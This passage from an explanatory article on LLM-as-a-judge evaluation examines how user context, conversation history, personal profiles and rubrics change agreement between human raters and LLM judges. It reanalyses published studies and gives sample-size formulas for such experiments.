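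The peer-review study may contain a similar gap. Nine models decided whether to accept or reject the submissions, once using model-written reviews and once using the original human reviews. Newsroom America reports that on 11.2% of submissions, all nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision when they used the model reviews, compared with 5.8% when they used the human ones. The human reviews may have been better, but the conference had also used them to make its decisions, so models that read them had more of the information behind those decisions.

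*LLMAdBench* has data for the top and bottom rows. Its raters and eight LLM judges compared 1,548 pairs of responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, once with a "Sponsored" label and once without. Adding the label moved the raters' favourite position from late in the answer to after its end. Seven of the eight judges favoured the position after the end in both conditions, so they matched the raters' favourite only when the advertisement was labelled.

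Across all six criteria, however, every judge matched the human verdicts on individual held-out test pairs less often with the label, by 1.2 to 3.6 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 50.3% to 47.9%. The judges agreed with each other slightly more, with average kappa rising from 0.38 to 0.40, and they changed their verdicts less often when the responses swapped places. Measured only by agreement between judges, the label would have looked like a small improvement.

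The drop in all eight judges' agreement scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because every judge was scored against the same human verdicts. If the raters were less consistent when the label was present, all eight scores would drop. Since the raters and the judges both saw both versions, the researchers could make the two missing comparisons without collecting new data. They could compare the judges' verdicts on labelled pairs with the raters' verdicts on unlabelled ones, and the reverse.

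### Checking against something outside the experiment

The four cells can't be used to tell a cue from a description of the reader, because in the table agreement doesn't rise for either until both the judge and the raters have the information. The middle rows can also mislead when the judge and the raters initially make the same mistakes. Suppose both are wrong on the same 30% of pairs, so they agree on 100%. If evidence then lets the judge correct two thirds of its errors, its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but its agreement with uninformed raters falls to 80%.

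Gold labels show when human raters and LLM judges make the same mistakes, and whether added information acts as evidence or only as a cue. Accuracy against the gold labels rises from 70% to 90% with evidence but stays at 70% with the cue, regardless of how agreement changes.

Most preference data has no gold labels. The best substitute is the majority vote of new raters who compare the same pairs without seeing the cue. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a majority label that is right about 84% of the time. An evaluator who improves from 70% to 90% accuracy would then match that label on 77% of pairs instead of 63%, while someone who blindly follows the cue would stay at 63%. The raters have to be new because if the votes behind the cue also supply the labels, anyone who copies the cue will seem to have improved.

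When the added information describes the user, the best panel for testing it is people who fit the description. If the user is a beginner, for example, real beginners can judge the answers without being told to think like beginners. If evaluators who see the description match the beginners' choices more often than evaluators who don't, the description has usefully clarified the question. If the evaluators who see it only match each other more often, they may be applying a stereotype, such as the idea that beginners always want the shorter answer.

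Two further controls are easy to run with an LLM judge. Researchers can deliberately give the judge wrong information for some pairs, to test whether it detects the error or follows the information anyway. They can also replace the information with instructions of similar length that don't contain it, because a longer prompt can change verdicts by itself, as it did in the experiment by Findeis and colleagues.

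Even when the standard is good, a single overall figure can hide changes in opposite directions. Kim points out that high agreement doesn't establish that a judge is rating the same quality as people, and cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Added information could easily help on some of those dimensions and hurt on others, so it makes sense to report the change separately for each criterion or type of request.

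### How many pairs it takes

Both conditions should use the same pairs, since otherwise one condition might have easier ones. The human raters should be different people in each condition, because someone who has already judged a pair may remember the verdict, and nobody can forget the information once they have seen it. Assigning raters at random keeps the two groups comparable. An LLM judge that starts each call afresh doesn't remember earlier calls, so the same model can be used in both conditions.

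Detecting a realistic change takes more pairs than many studies have. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the agreement rates without and with the information. If each condition uses a separate set of pairs, the number needed per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For a rise from 70% to 75%, this is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 pairs per condition and 2,500 in total. With 100 pairs per condition, agreement would have to rise from 70% to about 86% to be detected as reliably. Kim notes that researchers don't usually justify the size of their validation samples. Measuring a change in agreement is different from validating a judge, but its sample size also needs to be justified.

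Using the same pairs in both conditions reduces the number. What matters then is $D$, the share of pairs on which the judge and the rater agree in one condition but not in the other:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{D}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

If the information creates agreement on 15% of pairs and removes it on 10%, $D$ is 0.25 and the study needs about 780 pairs. Using different raters in the two conditions increases $D$. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs, replacing one with the other changes whether the rater matches a fixed judge verdict on the remaining 20%, even if the information has no effect. Using several raters per pair would reduce this noise.

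When only the judge gets the added information, its verdicts with and without that information can be compared against the same set of human verdicts. If the information makes the judge newly agree with the human on 10% of pairs and newly disagree on 5%, about 470 pairs with one human verdict each are enough to detect the change. This is by far the cheapest experiment, but it covers only two of the four cells in the full design.

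The margin of error for the change should come from bootstrapping the pairs, with each redrawn pair keeping all its verdicts from both conditions and from every rater and judge. Treating the verdicts as independent observations would usually make the result look more certain than it is. Kohli resampled items this way 10,000 times and cautions that the resulting intervals apply only to the nine judges in the study, since a different panel might behave differently.

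If several pairs come from one request, the request is the unit to resample. *LLMAdBench* has 1,548 pairs from 258 conversations, six from each, and kept all the pairs from a conversation together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The formula for correlated judges also works here. If changes in agreement had a correlation of 0.2 within a conversation, six pairs would be equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.2), or three, independent pairs, and the whole dataset to about 770.

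## Telling evaluators about the user and the request

When a query is underspecified, evaluators have to guess who is asking. For example, if someone asks whether coffee is good for you, an answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit a healthy person but not someone with high blood pressure. Malaviya and colleagues tested whether supplying the missing information makes raters and judges agree more.

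### How often something is missing

GPT-4o classified a sample of 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena. A query could belong to several types. About 76% were open-ended, 19% were subjective, 18% were incomplete, 2% were ambiguous, and 27% had a short, definite answer.

The 76% probably overstates the problem, because an open-ended request can still be clear enough to judge. The next step was stricter, counting only queries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all classified as needing more context for a useful answer. There were 1,881 such queries, or 53%.

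For those queries, the models wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. One query came from someone who was about to make their first pumpkin pie and wanted help. Three of its follow-up questions were about the following:

| Topic of the question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Dietary restrictions | None, gluten-free, dairy-free, vegan, low-sugar |
| Size of the pie | 4–6 servings, 8–10 servings, 12 or more |
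| Time for baking | Under an hour, one to two hours, longer |

The researchers kept a question only if all three models judged it important, which left about nine per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other. Together, the answers might describe a vegan who wants a small pie in under an hour. Only an evaluator who knows this has reason to reject a recipe with eggs.

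To check their quality, 251 people reviewed the questions and answers for 154 of the queries. They considered 76% of the questions important, and 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. By that measure, about two of the nine details an evaluator sees don't matter much. The bigger limitation is that the context doesn't describe a real user, so nobody can say which response the user would have preferred.

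### What happened to agreement

The study compared three pairs of models that ranked next to each other on Chatbot Arena in 2024. In the first setting, neither the models nor the evaluators had the context. In the second, only the evaluators had it, so they judged responses written without it. In the third, the models had it too and could adapt their responses.

For each pair of models and each setting, three human raters compared the responses to 100 queries, and five LLM judges compared the responses to all 1,881. No model judged a pair that included its own responses.

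| Models compared | Evaluators | Nobody has context | Evaluators have it | Models have it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Raters | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | Judges | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Raters | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | Judges | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Raters | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
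| | Judges | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Agreement rose by 2.7 to 8.7 points among raters and by 2.7 to 10.9 points among judges. All six of the judges' increases were statistically significant, but only one of the raters' was (the 8.7 points for Claude and Llama when the models also had the context). In a July 2025 summary, Malaviya and colleagues write that context significantly improves agreement among both people and models, which overstates the result for the raters. More of the judges' increases were significant partly because the judges compared almost 19 times as many responses.

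These rates are the share of verdicts that matched the majority. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, chance would produce rates of 63% for the raters and 56% for the judges, so without context the raters were only 3 to 8 points above chance.

The published figures are detailed enough to recover the ordinary agreement rate for raters. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash without context, the win rates imply that 82 of the 100 comparisons had a majority verdict, so all three raters differed on the other 18. If $u$ is the number of unanimous comparisons, the majority-match rate gives

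$$70.67 = u + \tfrac{2}{3}(82-u) + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 18$$

and $u$ is 30. Doing this for every pair of models and adding up the results gives the following votes on 300 comparisons per setting:

| | Nobody has context | Evaluators have it | Models have it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters agreed | 77 | 93 | 107 |
| Two agreed | 170 | 175 | 161 |
| All three differed | 53 | 32 | 32 |
| Agreement between two raters | 45% | 50% | 54% |

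Ordinary agreement rose by about six points when the raters had the context and by nine when the models had it too. If the 300 comparisons are independent, each rise has a margin of error of about six points, so the nine-point rise is probably real and the six-point rise is borderline. Even with context, two raters agreed on only about half the comparisons, less than the 63% that Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench with ties included. Some of that difference may be because the models were closely matched.

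The judges' rise is harder to interpret because they almost stopped calling ties. "Tie" was their most common verdict on 6–8% of comparisons without context and on less than 1% with it. Calling fewer ties raises the majority-match rate by itself. Five evaluators choosing at random would have a rate of about 64% if they called a tie 8% of the time, and about 69% if they never did. Up to five points of the judges' rise could therefore come from calling fewer ties. That can't explain the whole rise, though, because the rises were only slightly smaller when the researchers left ties out.

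### Context or checklist

The evaluators with context also followed a different procedure. Before giving an overall preference, raters had to mark whether each response satisfied each answer in the context, usually about 18 marks in all. The judges' prompt similarly told them to check both responses against every answer, then choose the response that incorporated more of the constraints and was the most relevant and complete. The prompt without context only asked which response was better.

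The experiment therefore changed two things at once, and either could have raised agreement. Evaluators who work through the same nine criteria will probably agree more, even if the criteria have little to do with what the user needs. The judges also had a new rule for choosing the winner.

Separating the two effects would require at least one more condition. Evaluators could see the context without having to check each item, or they could check the responses against an equally long context from a different user, such as someone who isn't vegan and has plenty of time to bake. If agreement rose as much with the wrong user's context, the checking would explain the increase, rather than the information about the user.

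Malaviya and colleagues report that the raters' majority-match rate was 77–83% when one response satisfied more of the context than the other. They suggest that the context gave raters more objective criteria for telling responses apart. But the result supports the checklist explanation at least as well, because these are the pairs in which a checklist favours one response.

The published table for this result also seems to contain a mistake. It reports agreement between raters, but its no-context row (68.0%, 64.0% and 73.2%) is identical to the judges' row in the main results. The raters' own figures were 70.7%, 66.0% and 71.3%. With those as the baseline, the gains are 11 to 13 points, instead of the 9 to 15 in the table. Even the corrected gains compare different sets of pairs, because the baseline covers all pairs and the other figures cover only pairs where one response satisfied more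 of the context. A fair baseline would be how often raters without context agreed on that smaller set.

The context also changed the reasons evaluators gave. GPT-4o sorted their written explanations into surface-level reasons, such as style, tone and length, and reasons about content, such as correctness and relevance. The share of surface-level reasons was 5 to 7 points lower with context. Some of this shift was almost guaranteed, because following the context counted as a reason about content, which evaluators could give only when they had context. The judges' prompt also told them to mention which parts of the context the better response had incorporated. The result would be more convincing if the researchers had excluded explanations that mention the context.

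### Whether raters and judges moved closer together

All the agreement figures above compare human raters with each other or LLM judges with each other. Each group could become more consistent while agreeing less with the other. Malaviya and colleagues don't report agreement between judges and humans on these comparisons, so the best available evidence is which model each group preferred. The table gives the percentage of majority verdicts for the first model, the second model and a tie.

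| First and second model | Who has context | Raters | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 40 / 49 / 11 | 39 / 53 / 8 |
| | Evaluators | 41 / 51 / 9 | 54 / 46 / 0 |
| | Evaluators and models | 53 / 33 / 14 | 68 / 32 / 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 59 / 38 / 4 | 47 / 47 / 6 |
| | Evaluators | 46 / 36 / 18 | 45 / 55 / 1 |
| | Evaluators and models | 56 / 24 / 20 | 75 / 24 / 0 |
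| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 39 / 54 / 7 | 55 / 39 / 6 |
| | Evaluators | 37 / 50 / 13 | 47 / 53 / 0 |
| | Evaluators and models | 49 / 34 / 16 | 64 / 36 / 0 |

The raters and judges differed more in how often they chose GPT-4o when everyone had the context, though much of that gap comes from ties. Without context, GPT-4o won 40% of the raters' verdicts and 39% of the judges'. With context, it won 53% of the raters' verdicts and 68% of the judges'. Excluding ties, it won 62% with the raters and 68% with the judges.

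With ties left out, the raters' and judges' win rates differed by an average of 10 points across the three pairs of models when nobody had the context, 8 when the evaluators had it, and 6 when the models had it too. This is weak evidence that the two groups moved slightly closer, because each of the raters' percentages comes from only 80 to 93 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 11 points. Two groups can also have identical win rates while disagreeing on many individual pairs. The researchers have released their data, so someone could calculate judge–human agreement for the queries that both groups judged.

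Raters and judges differ in how often they call ties. In most cases, raters called more ties when they had context, probably because both responses were often good enough for the user. The judges nearly always picked a winner. Malaviya and colleagues attribute this to the judges' explicit checks, which lead them to prefer one response even when it fits the context only slightly better.

The context also reversed some rankings, but for different reasons among the LLM judges and the human raters. When only the evaluators had it, the responses were the same as before, so any reversal came from the judging. The judges changed their preferred model in two pairs, GPT-4o against Gemini and Gemma against Jamba, and went from nearly even to favouring Llama over Claude. The raters didn't change their preferred model in any pair. They preferred GPT-4o and Gemma only when the models had the context too,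 which changed the responses. This may mean that GPT-4o and Gemma adapt better to a user, but it doesn't show that context changes how people judge a given response. Gemini's original lead over GPT-4o was also only 40 comparisons to 33, which could easily be due to chance.

Itzhak and colleagues found an even larger effect of changing the request. Their LLM judges always had a description of the user, such as a beginner or an advanced developer. When the user was a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 3% of the original coding problems. After a model rewrote the problems to suit the beginner, GPT-5.1 won on 77%. With neutral rewording it won on only 6%, so rewording alone didn't cause the increase.

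In a small check of those judges, six graduate students compared responses from the point of view of a described user. On 24 comparisons with the original problems, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the judges 89%. These were relatively easy cases, because the researchers had kept only short responses and comparisons on which at least two judges agreed. Agreement was low on eight comparisons with personalised problems, where the responses were longer, and Itzhak and colleagues call that result inconclusive. All the evaluators had the description of the user, so the check can't show whether the description helped.

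Malaviya and colleagues compared judge and human ratings directly in one experiment. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored GPT-4o's ordinary responses from 1 to 5 for different kinds of user, and people did the same for 75 queries. The correlation between the judge's and the raters' scores was 0.65 when the users differed by age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, each based on only 25 queries. The judge rated GPT-4o's default answers as best suited to Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged users. The correlation of 0.28 is weak support for the finding that they suit better-off users best. It also suggests that a judge and a rater can both be told who the user is and still assess that person's needs differently.

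### How much of a conversation to show

Sometimes the missing information is in an earlier part of the conversation. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied how much of the earlier conversation crowd workers could see. They used 40 conversations in which one person asked for a film recommendation and another recommended films. Three raters scored one reply from each conversation for relevance (yes or no) and usefulness (on a three-point scale). Raters saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation. In three more versions, they saw a short substitute instead. The table gives Cohen's kappa between raters.

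| What raters saw of the earlier conversation | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request or preference, in their own words | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's description of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed more on relevance when they saw more of the conversation, but they agreed most on usefulness when they saw part of it and least when they saw all of it. For usefulness only, raters also saw the user's next message, which sometimes conflicted with the earlier conversation. For example, the reply might recommend a film that the user had already mentioned, and the user might then say they planned to watch it. Usefulness is easy to judge from the user's reaction alone, but a rater who has read the whole conversation has to decide whether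 a repeated recommendation is useful.

Agreement was higher with the user's own words than with either kind of text from GPT-4. The dataset probably helped, because people in it usually state their preference early and stick to it. Some raters commented that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions, and Siro and colleagues suspect that inaccuracies in GPT-4's text also lowered agreement. With only 40 conversations, the margin of error on each kappa is probably around 0.2, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about Malaviya and colleagues' contexts, which were all written by models.

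More surprisingly, raters who saw none of the earlier conversation and raters who saw all of it gave the same usefulness label to only 15% of the replies, even though agreement within each group was moderate or better. Random guessing among three equally common labels would produce 33% agreement. Raters who didn't see the earlier conversation were generally more positive, perhaps because they had no evidence of what was wrong with the reply.

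The raters who saw no context agreed with each other on usefulness more than those who saw all of it, but often on a different label from the one the second group chose. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they couldn't check which group was closer to the users' opinions. Their experiment also used human ratings of single replies. A general tendency to rate positively might affect pairwise comparisons less, since it would apply to both responses.

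### Judging on behalf of a particular person

Using real people's choices solves the problem of invented users. A researcher can describe someone to a judge, ask which of two responses that person would prefer, and compare the verdict with what the person chose. The judge is then measured against one person's preference instead of a majority label.

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, using four datasets and models that are now old. GPT-4, the best of them, matched the person's own choice 72.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 95% on Reddit posts, 73% on PRISM (a set of chatbot conversations with people from 75 countries), 64% on survey questions and 59% on reactions to upsetting news stories. The Reddit result is probably weak evidence about personal preferences, because one of the two responses openly reflected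 the person's characteristics.

The experiment also varied how much the judge knew about each person. Adding up the correct answers in the published results gives GPT-4's overall accuracy:

| What GPT-4 knew | Survey questions | PRISM conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 61.2% | 70.6% |
| Religion only | 58.8% | 72.7% |

On the survey questions, agreement was nearly five points higher with the full profile than with religion alone. On PRISM, the full profile didn't improve GPT-4's agreement, although it raised Command R+'s by about five points. Dong and colleagues think one PRISM response was often so much better that most people would have chosen it whatever their profile. If so, GPT-4's 73% agreement mostly measures its ability to pick a generally good response, and a high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge used what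 it knows about the user.

GPT-4's certainty ratings reflected, to some extent, whether it had enough information. The researchers asked it to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and counted 80 or more as high. With full profiles, it was highly certain on 480 of 3,015 survey questions and right on 80% of them. It was highly certain on only ten when given just the person's religion. A developer could therefore accept only high-certainty verdicts, but even with full profiles that would leave 84% of the survey questions without a verdict.

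People do no better than GPT-4 with the same descriptions. Three raters read the profile for each of 300 survey questions and predicted the person's answer. Their majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, and two raters agreed on about 60% of questions. The profiles seem to contain too little information to predict someone's opinions. So in a study where raters and a judge both pretend to be a described user, each may be wrong about that user more than a third of the time.

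A person's previous choices might be more informative than their demographics. The judge prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) includes the user's earlier conversations, the two responses to each, and which one the user chose. The default prompt in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has the judge use any context it gets about the person. If there is none, the prompt suggests speculating about the person's preferences, which makes explicit the guessing that evaluators of underspecified queries have to do anyway.

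In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a record of a rater's past choices helps an LLM judge predict new ones. They collected 4,200 verdicts from 32 trained raters, who compared chatbot responses for either helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose "neutral". The raters later watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. For each rater, the judge saw between one and eight examples from a pool of 40 verdicts and then predicted another 60. Some versions also gave the judge the rater's explanations or a log of what the rater had clicked on and read. The table gives average accuracy across four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

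| What the judge saw about the rater | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past verdicts and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past verdicts and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Random guessing among the three options would give 33%. Past verdicts helped a little and explanations helped more, while the logs cancelled out most or all of the benefit. The best recommended setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight verdicts and explanations, improved from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. He and colleagues chose it from 64 combinations after seeing the results, so those gains are probably somewhat inflated.

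The judge did learn something specific to each rater. When it was given another person's examples instead, its average accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But the researchers found no significant improvement over always guessing the rater's own most frequent verdict without reading the responses.

The judge also did poorly when a rater disagreed with other people. On about a fifth of the items, the rater disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged them, and the judge matched the rater's verdict on 36–37% of these. He et al. point out that following the majority would score zero on these items, but random guessing would score 33%.

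How readily a rater calls a tie is much of what the judge would need to know. On helpfulness, raters who chose "neutral" more often were far harder to predict, with a correlation of −0.89 between their share of neutral verdicts and their predictability. The correlation was much weaker on harmlessness. The habit also seems fairly stable. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the share of neutral verdicts on one task correlated at 0.73 with the share on the other. A count of a rater's past ties is easy to collect, so researchers should try giving it to the judge before they pay raters to explain their decisions aloud.

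## Giving evaluators written criteria

Evaluators who get a rubric or checklist first answer several narrow questions about each response, such as whether it mentions a known side effect. A rule then combines the answers into a verdict. Agreement can rise because everyone looks for the same things, or because the rule sets how much each one counts.

### From criteria to a verdict

Some rubrics cover a whole task. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, has 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. A rubric for a single request can be more specific, but it takes much more work. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 101 research questions. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second worked on them with the first until both approved, and a third made the final check. Each question has 20 to 43 criteria. The project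 took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per question.

The criteria also need weights, which in *ResearchRubrics* run from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something that an acceptable response must have, a smaller positive weight marks a desirable extra, and a negative weight penalises mistakes or irrelevant material. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $c_i(r)$ is 1 when response $r$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the response's score is

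$$S(r) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(r)$$

In a pairwise comparison, the response with the higher score wins.

Suppose two raters compare two blog posts about Hawaii, A and B. Rater 1 thinks accuracy matters five times as much as any other criterion, while rater 2 weights all criteria equally. The table shows which post each rater thinks meets each criterion.

| Criterion | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 1's weight | Rater 2's weight |
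|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts about the islands are right | A | A | 5 | 1 |
| It explains how to reach each place | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| The opening makes people want to read on | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| It sounds like someone who was there | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| It is a suitable length | A | B | 1 | 1 |
| Result | A wins 6–3 | B wins 4–1 | | |

The raters choose different posts even though they agree on four of the five criteria. Their disagreement about length doesn't matter here. With equal weights, both would choose B (3–2 and 4–1), and with rater 1's weights, both would choose A (6–3 and 5–4). A rubric that fixed either set of weights would make them choose the same post without changing either rater's mind about what makes a good blog post, because whoever wrote the rubric would have decided how much each criterion counts.

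In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used a different rule for some comparisons. They counted one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Under that rule, neither rater in the example would have a winner. Huynh and colleagues found that such conservative rules tended to lower agreement between judges and raters.

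The scale evaluators use to score responses may also affect which response wins. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges' scores for MT-Bench answers were inconsistent across scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, so a narrow win on one scale could be a tie or a loss on another.

### How well people and judges agree on single criteria

Narrow questions don't guarantee high agreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts in which 186 physicians marked a criterion as met or not met. Nearly all cases had two physicians. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but kappa is only about 0.36, because physicians who mark "met" 77% of the time would often agree by chance.

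An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 (2025), agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other on whether written criteria were met. The healthcare review by Li and colleagues reports macro F1 scores of 0.57–0.71 between the model and physicians, and 0.57–0.73 between physicians. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and a grader that always answered "met" would get only about 0.44.

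Rewording the criteria would probably remove only some of the disagreement. In Borgohain and Mariathas' analysis, which criterion the physicians were applying explained less than 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13% of cases without such gaps, even when the medicine itself was uncertain. A rubric can't replace what the user left out. (Information gaps didn't explain much of the overall variation either, only about 3%.)

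LLM judges can also apply the same criterion more or less strictly than people do. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), when experts marked a criterion as not met, the three LLM judges agreed 89–98% of the time. The judges marked criteria as met less often than the experts did, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. A uniformly strict judge might still pick the right response in a pair, but not if one response fully meets a few criteria and the other partly meets many.

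*RubricEval* (2026), a test of 3,486 verdicts on single criteria, found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they assessed a whole checklist at once. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that many instruction-following benchmarks use as a judge, was right on only 56% of the harder verdicts.

### Whether checklists improve pairwise verdicts

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this on 885 pairs with human labels. GPT-4o wrote checklists using six methods. Eight judges, GPT-4o and seven smaller open models, then compared each pair ten times, five in each order.

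Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Small models gained only slightly from checklists, though, and GPT-4o did worst with one of them. No method of writing checklists was best for every judge. One method used the prompts from Cook and colleagues' *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024), which had reported that model-written checklists make judges agree more with human raters. Without their original examples, those prompts worked best for three judges.

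Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when a judge's ten verdicts on a pair were inconsistent. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. A checklist probably helps less when a judge already gives the same verdict every time.

Some checklist items moved the smallest judge away from the human verdicts, mostly by a small amount. The researchers reviewed a sample of these items and found that more than 85% looked usable, and most of those overlapped with criteria that people had written. This may mean that raters don't always apply the criteria they would put in a rubric.

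The same rubric can also help one judge and hurt another. Huynh and colleagues gave human raters the original criteria for student essays. They gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, either those criteria or an edited version with three example essays and more context. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how often two evaluators put a pair of essays in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders. On one set of essays, the edits raised GPT-4o's agreement with raters on all five criteria, including from 0.45 to 0.55 on word choice. The edits significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three criteria, including from 0.55 to 0.51 on word choice. There may be no rubric that is better for all judges, so a developer has to test a rubric on the judge that will use it.

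### Criteria written by people and by models

Writing a rubric by hand takes a long time, so many developers let a model write it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy this loses. For each request in 1,147 pairs with known human preferences, two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged them. The writers didn't see the responses, so they couldn't fit the criteria to the winner. LLM judges compared each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human one. The table shows how often four of the judges matched the human preference.

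| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

LLM judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written criteria than with criteria they wrote themselves. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers deliberately kept pairs that mislead judges. In many of these pairs, the worse response was much longer, better formatted or more confidently worded, which explains how DeepSeek could score below chance without a rubric.

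Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models' criteria covered only 26–54% of the human criteria, and more than half of what the models wrote matched no human criterion. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The model's rubric instead checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% and calculates a figure scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

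Newer judges still seem to have the same problem. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark. It scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself.

A model can write much better criteria if it learns them from human choices. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, pairs of responses with known preferences and asked which criterion would distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. They kept the criteria that best predicted preferences and selected six for each new request. With these, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with criteria it wrote without this method. The learned criteria came from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the criteria may still reflect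 preferences specific to that dataset's raters.

People sometimes prefer model-written criteria to human-written ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had people compare three kinds of rubrics for research questions. Rubrics from its automated method won 70% of their comparisons, simpler model-written ones won 40%, and human-written ones from an earlier dataset won 28%. But these figures only show which rubrics people preferred, and a rubric that looks thorough may not lead to better verdicts.

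A good rubric works only if the judge follows it. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one response failed this requirement, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues saw several failures like this, which partly explains why accuracy levelled off at about 85% with human rubrics.

### Clearer criteria that only the judges agree on

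If judges disagree about a criterion, a natural response is to clarify it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this without using any human labels to guide the edits. They split rubrics into small clauses and used five judges from three companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to find the clauses that caused the most disagreement. A model then rewrote those clauses. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert scores, the results were:

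| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree with each other more, but it didn't bring them measurably closer to the experts. The likely reason is that an unclear clause has several possible readings, and the rewriting model had no information about which one the experts had used, so the judges followed whichever one it picked. On two other datasets, one of them from HealthBench, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with the experts clearly improved.

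Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, and then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what each clause should mean. That would still save most of the human work. Letting a model expand the criteria seems riskier. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, reports that having models elaborate on human rubrics has lowered agreement.

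### What a rubric leaves out

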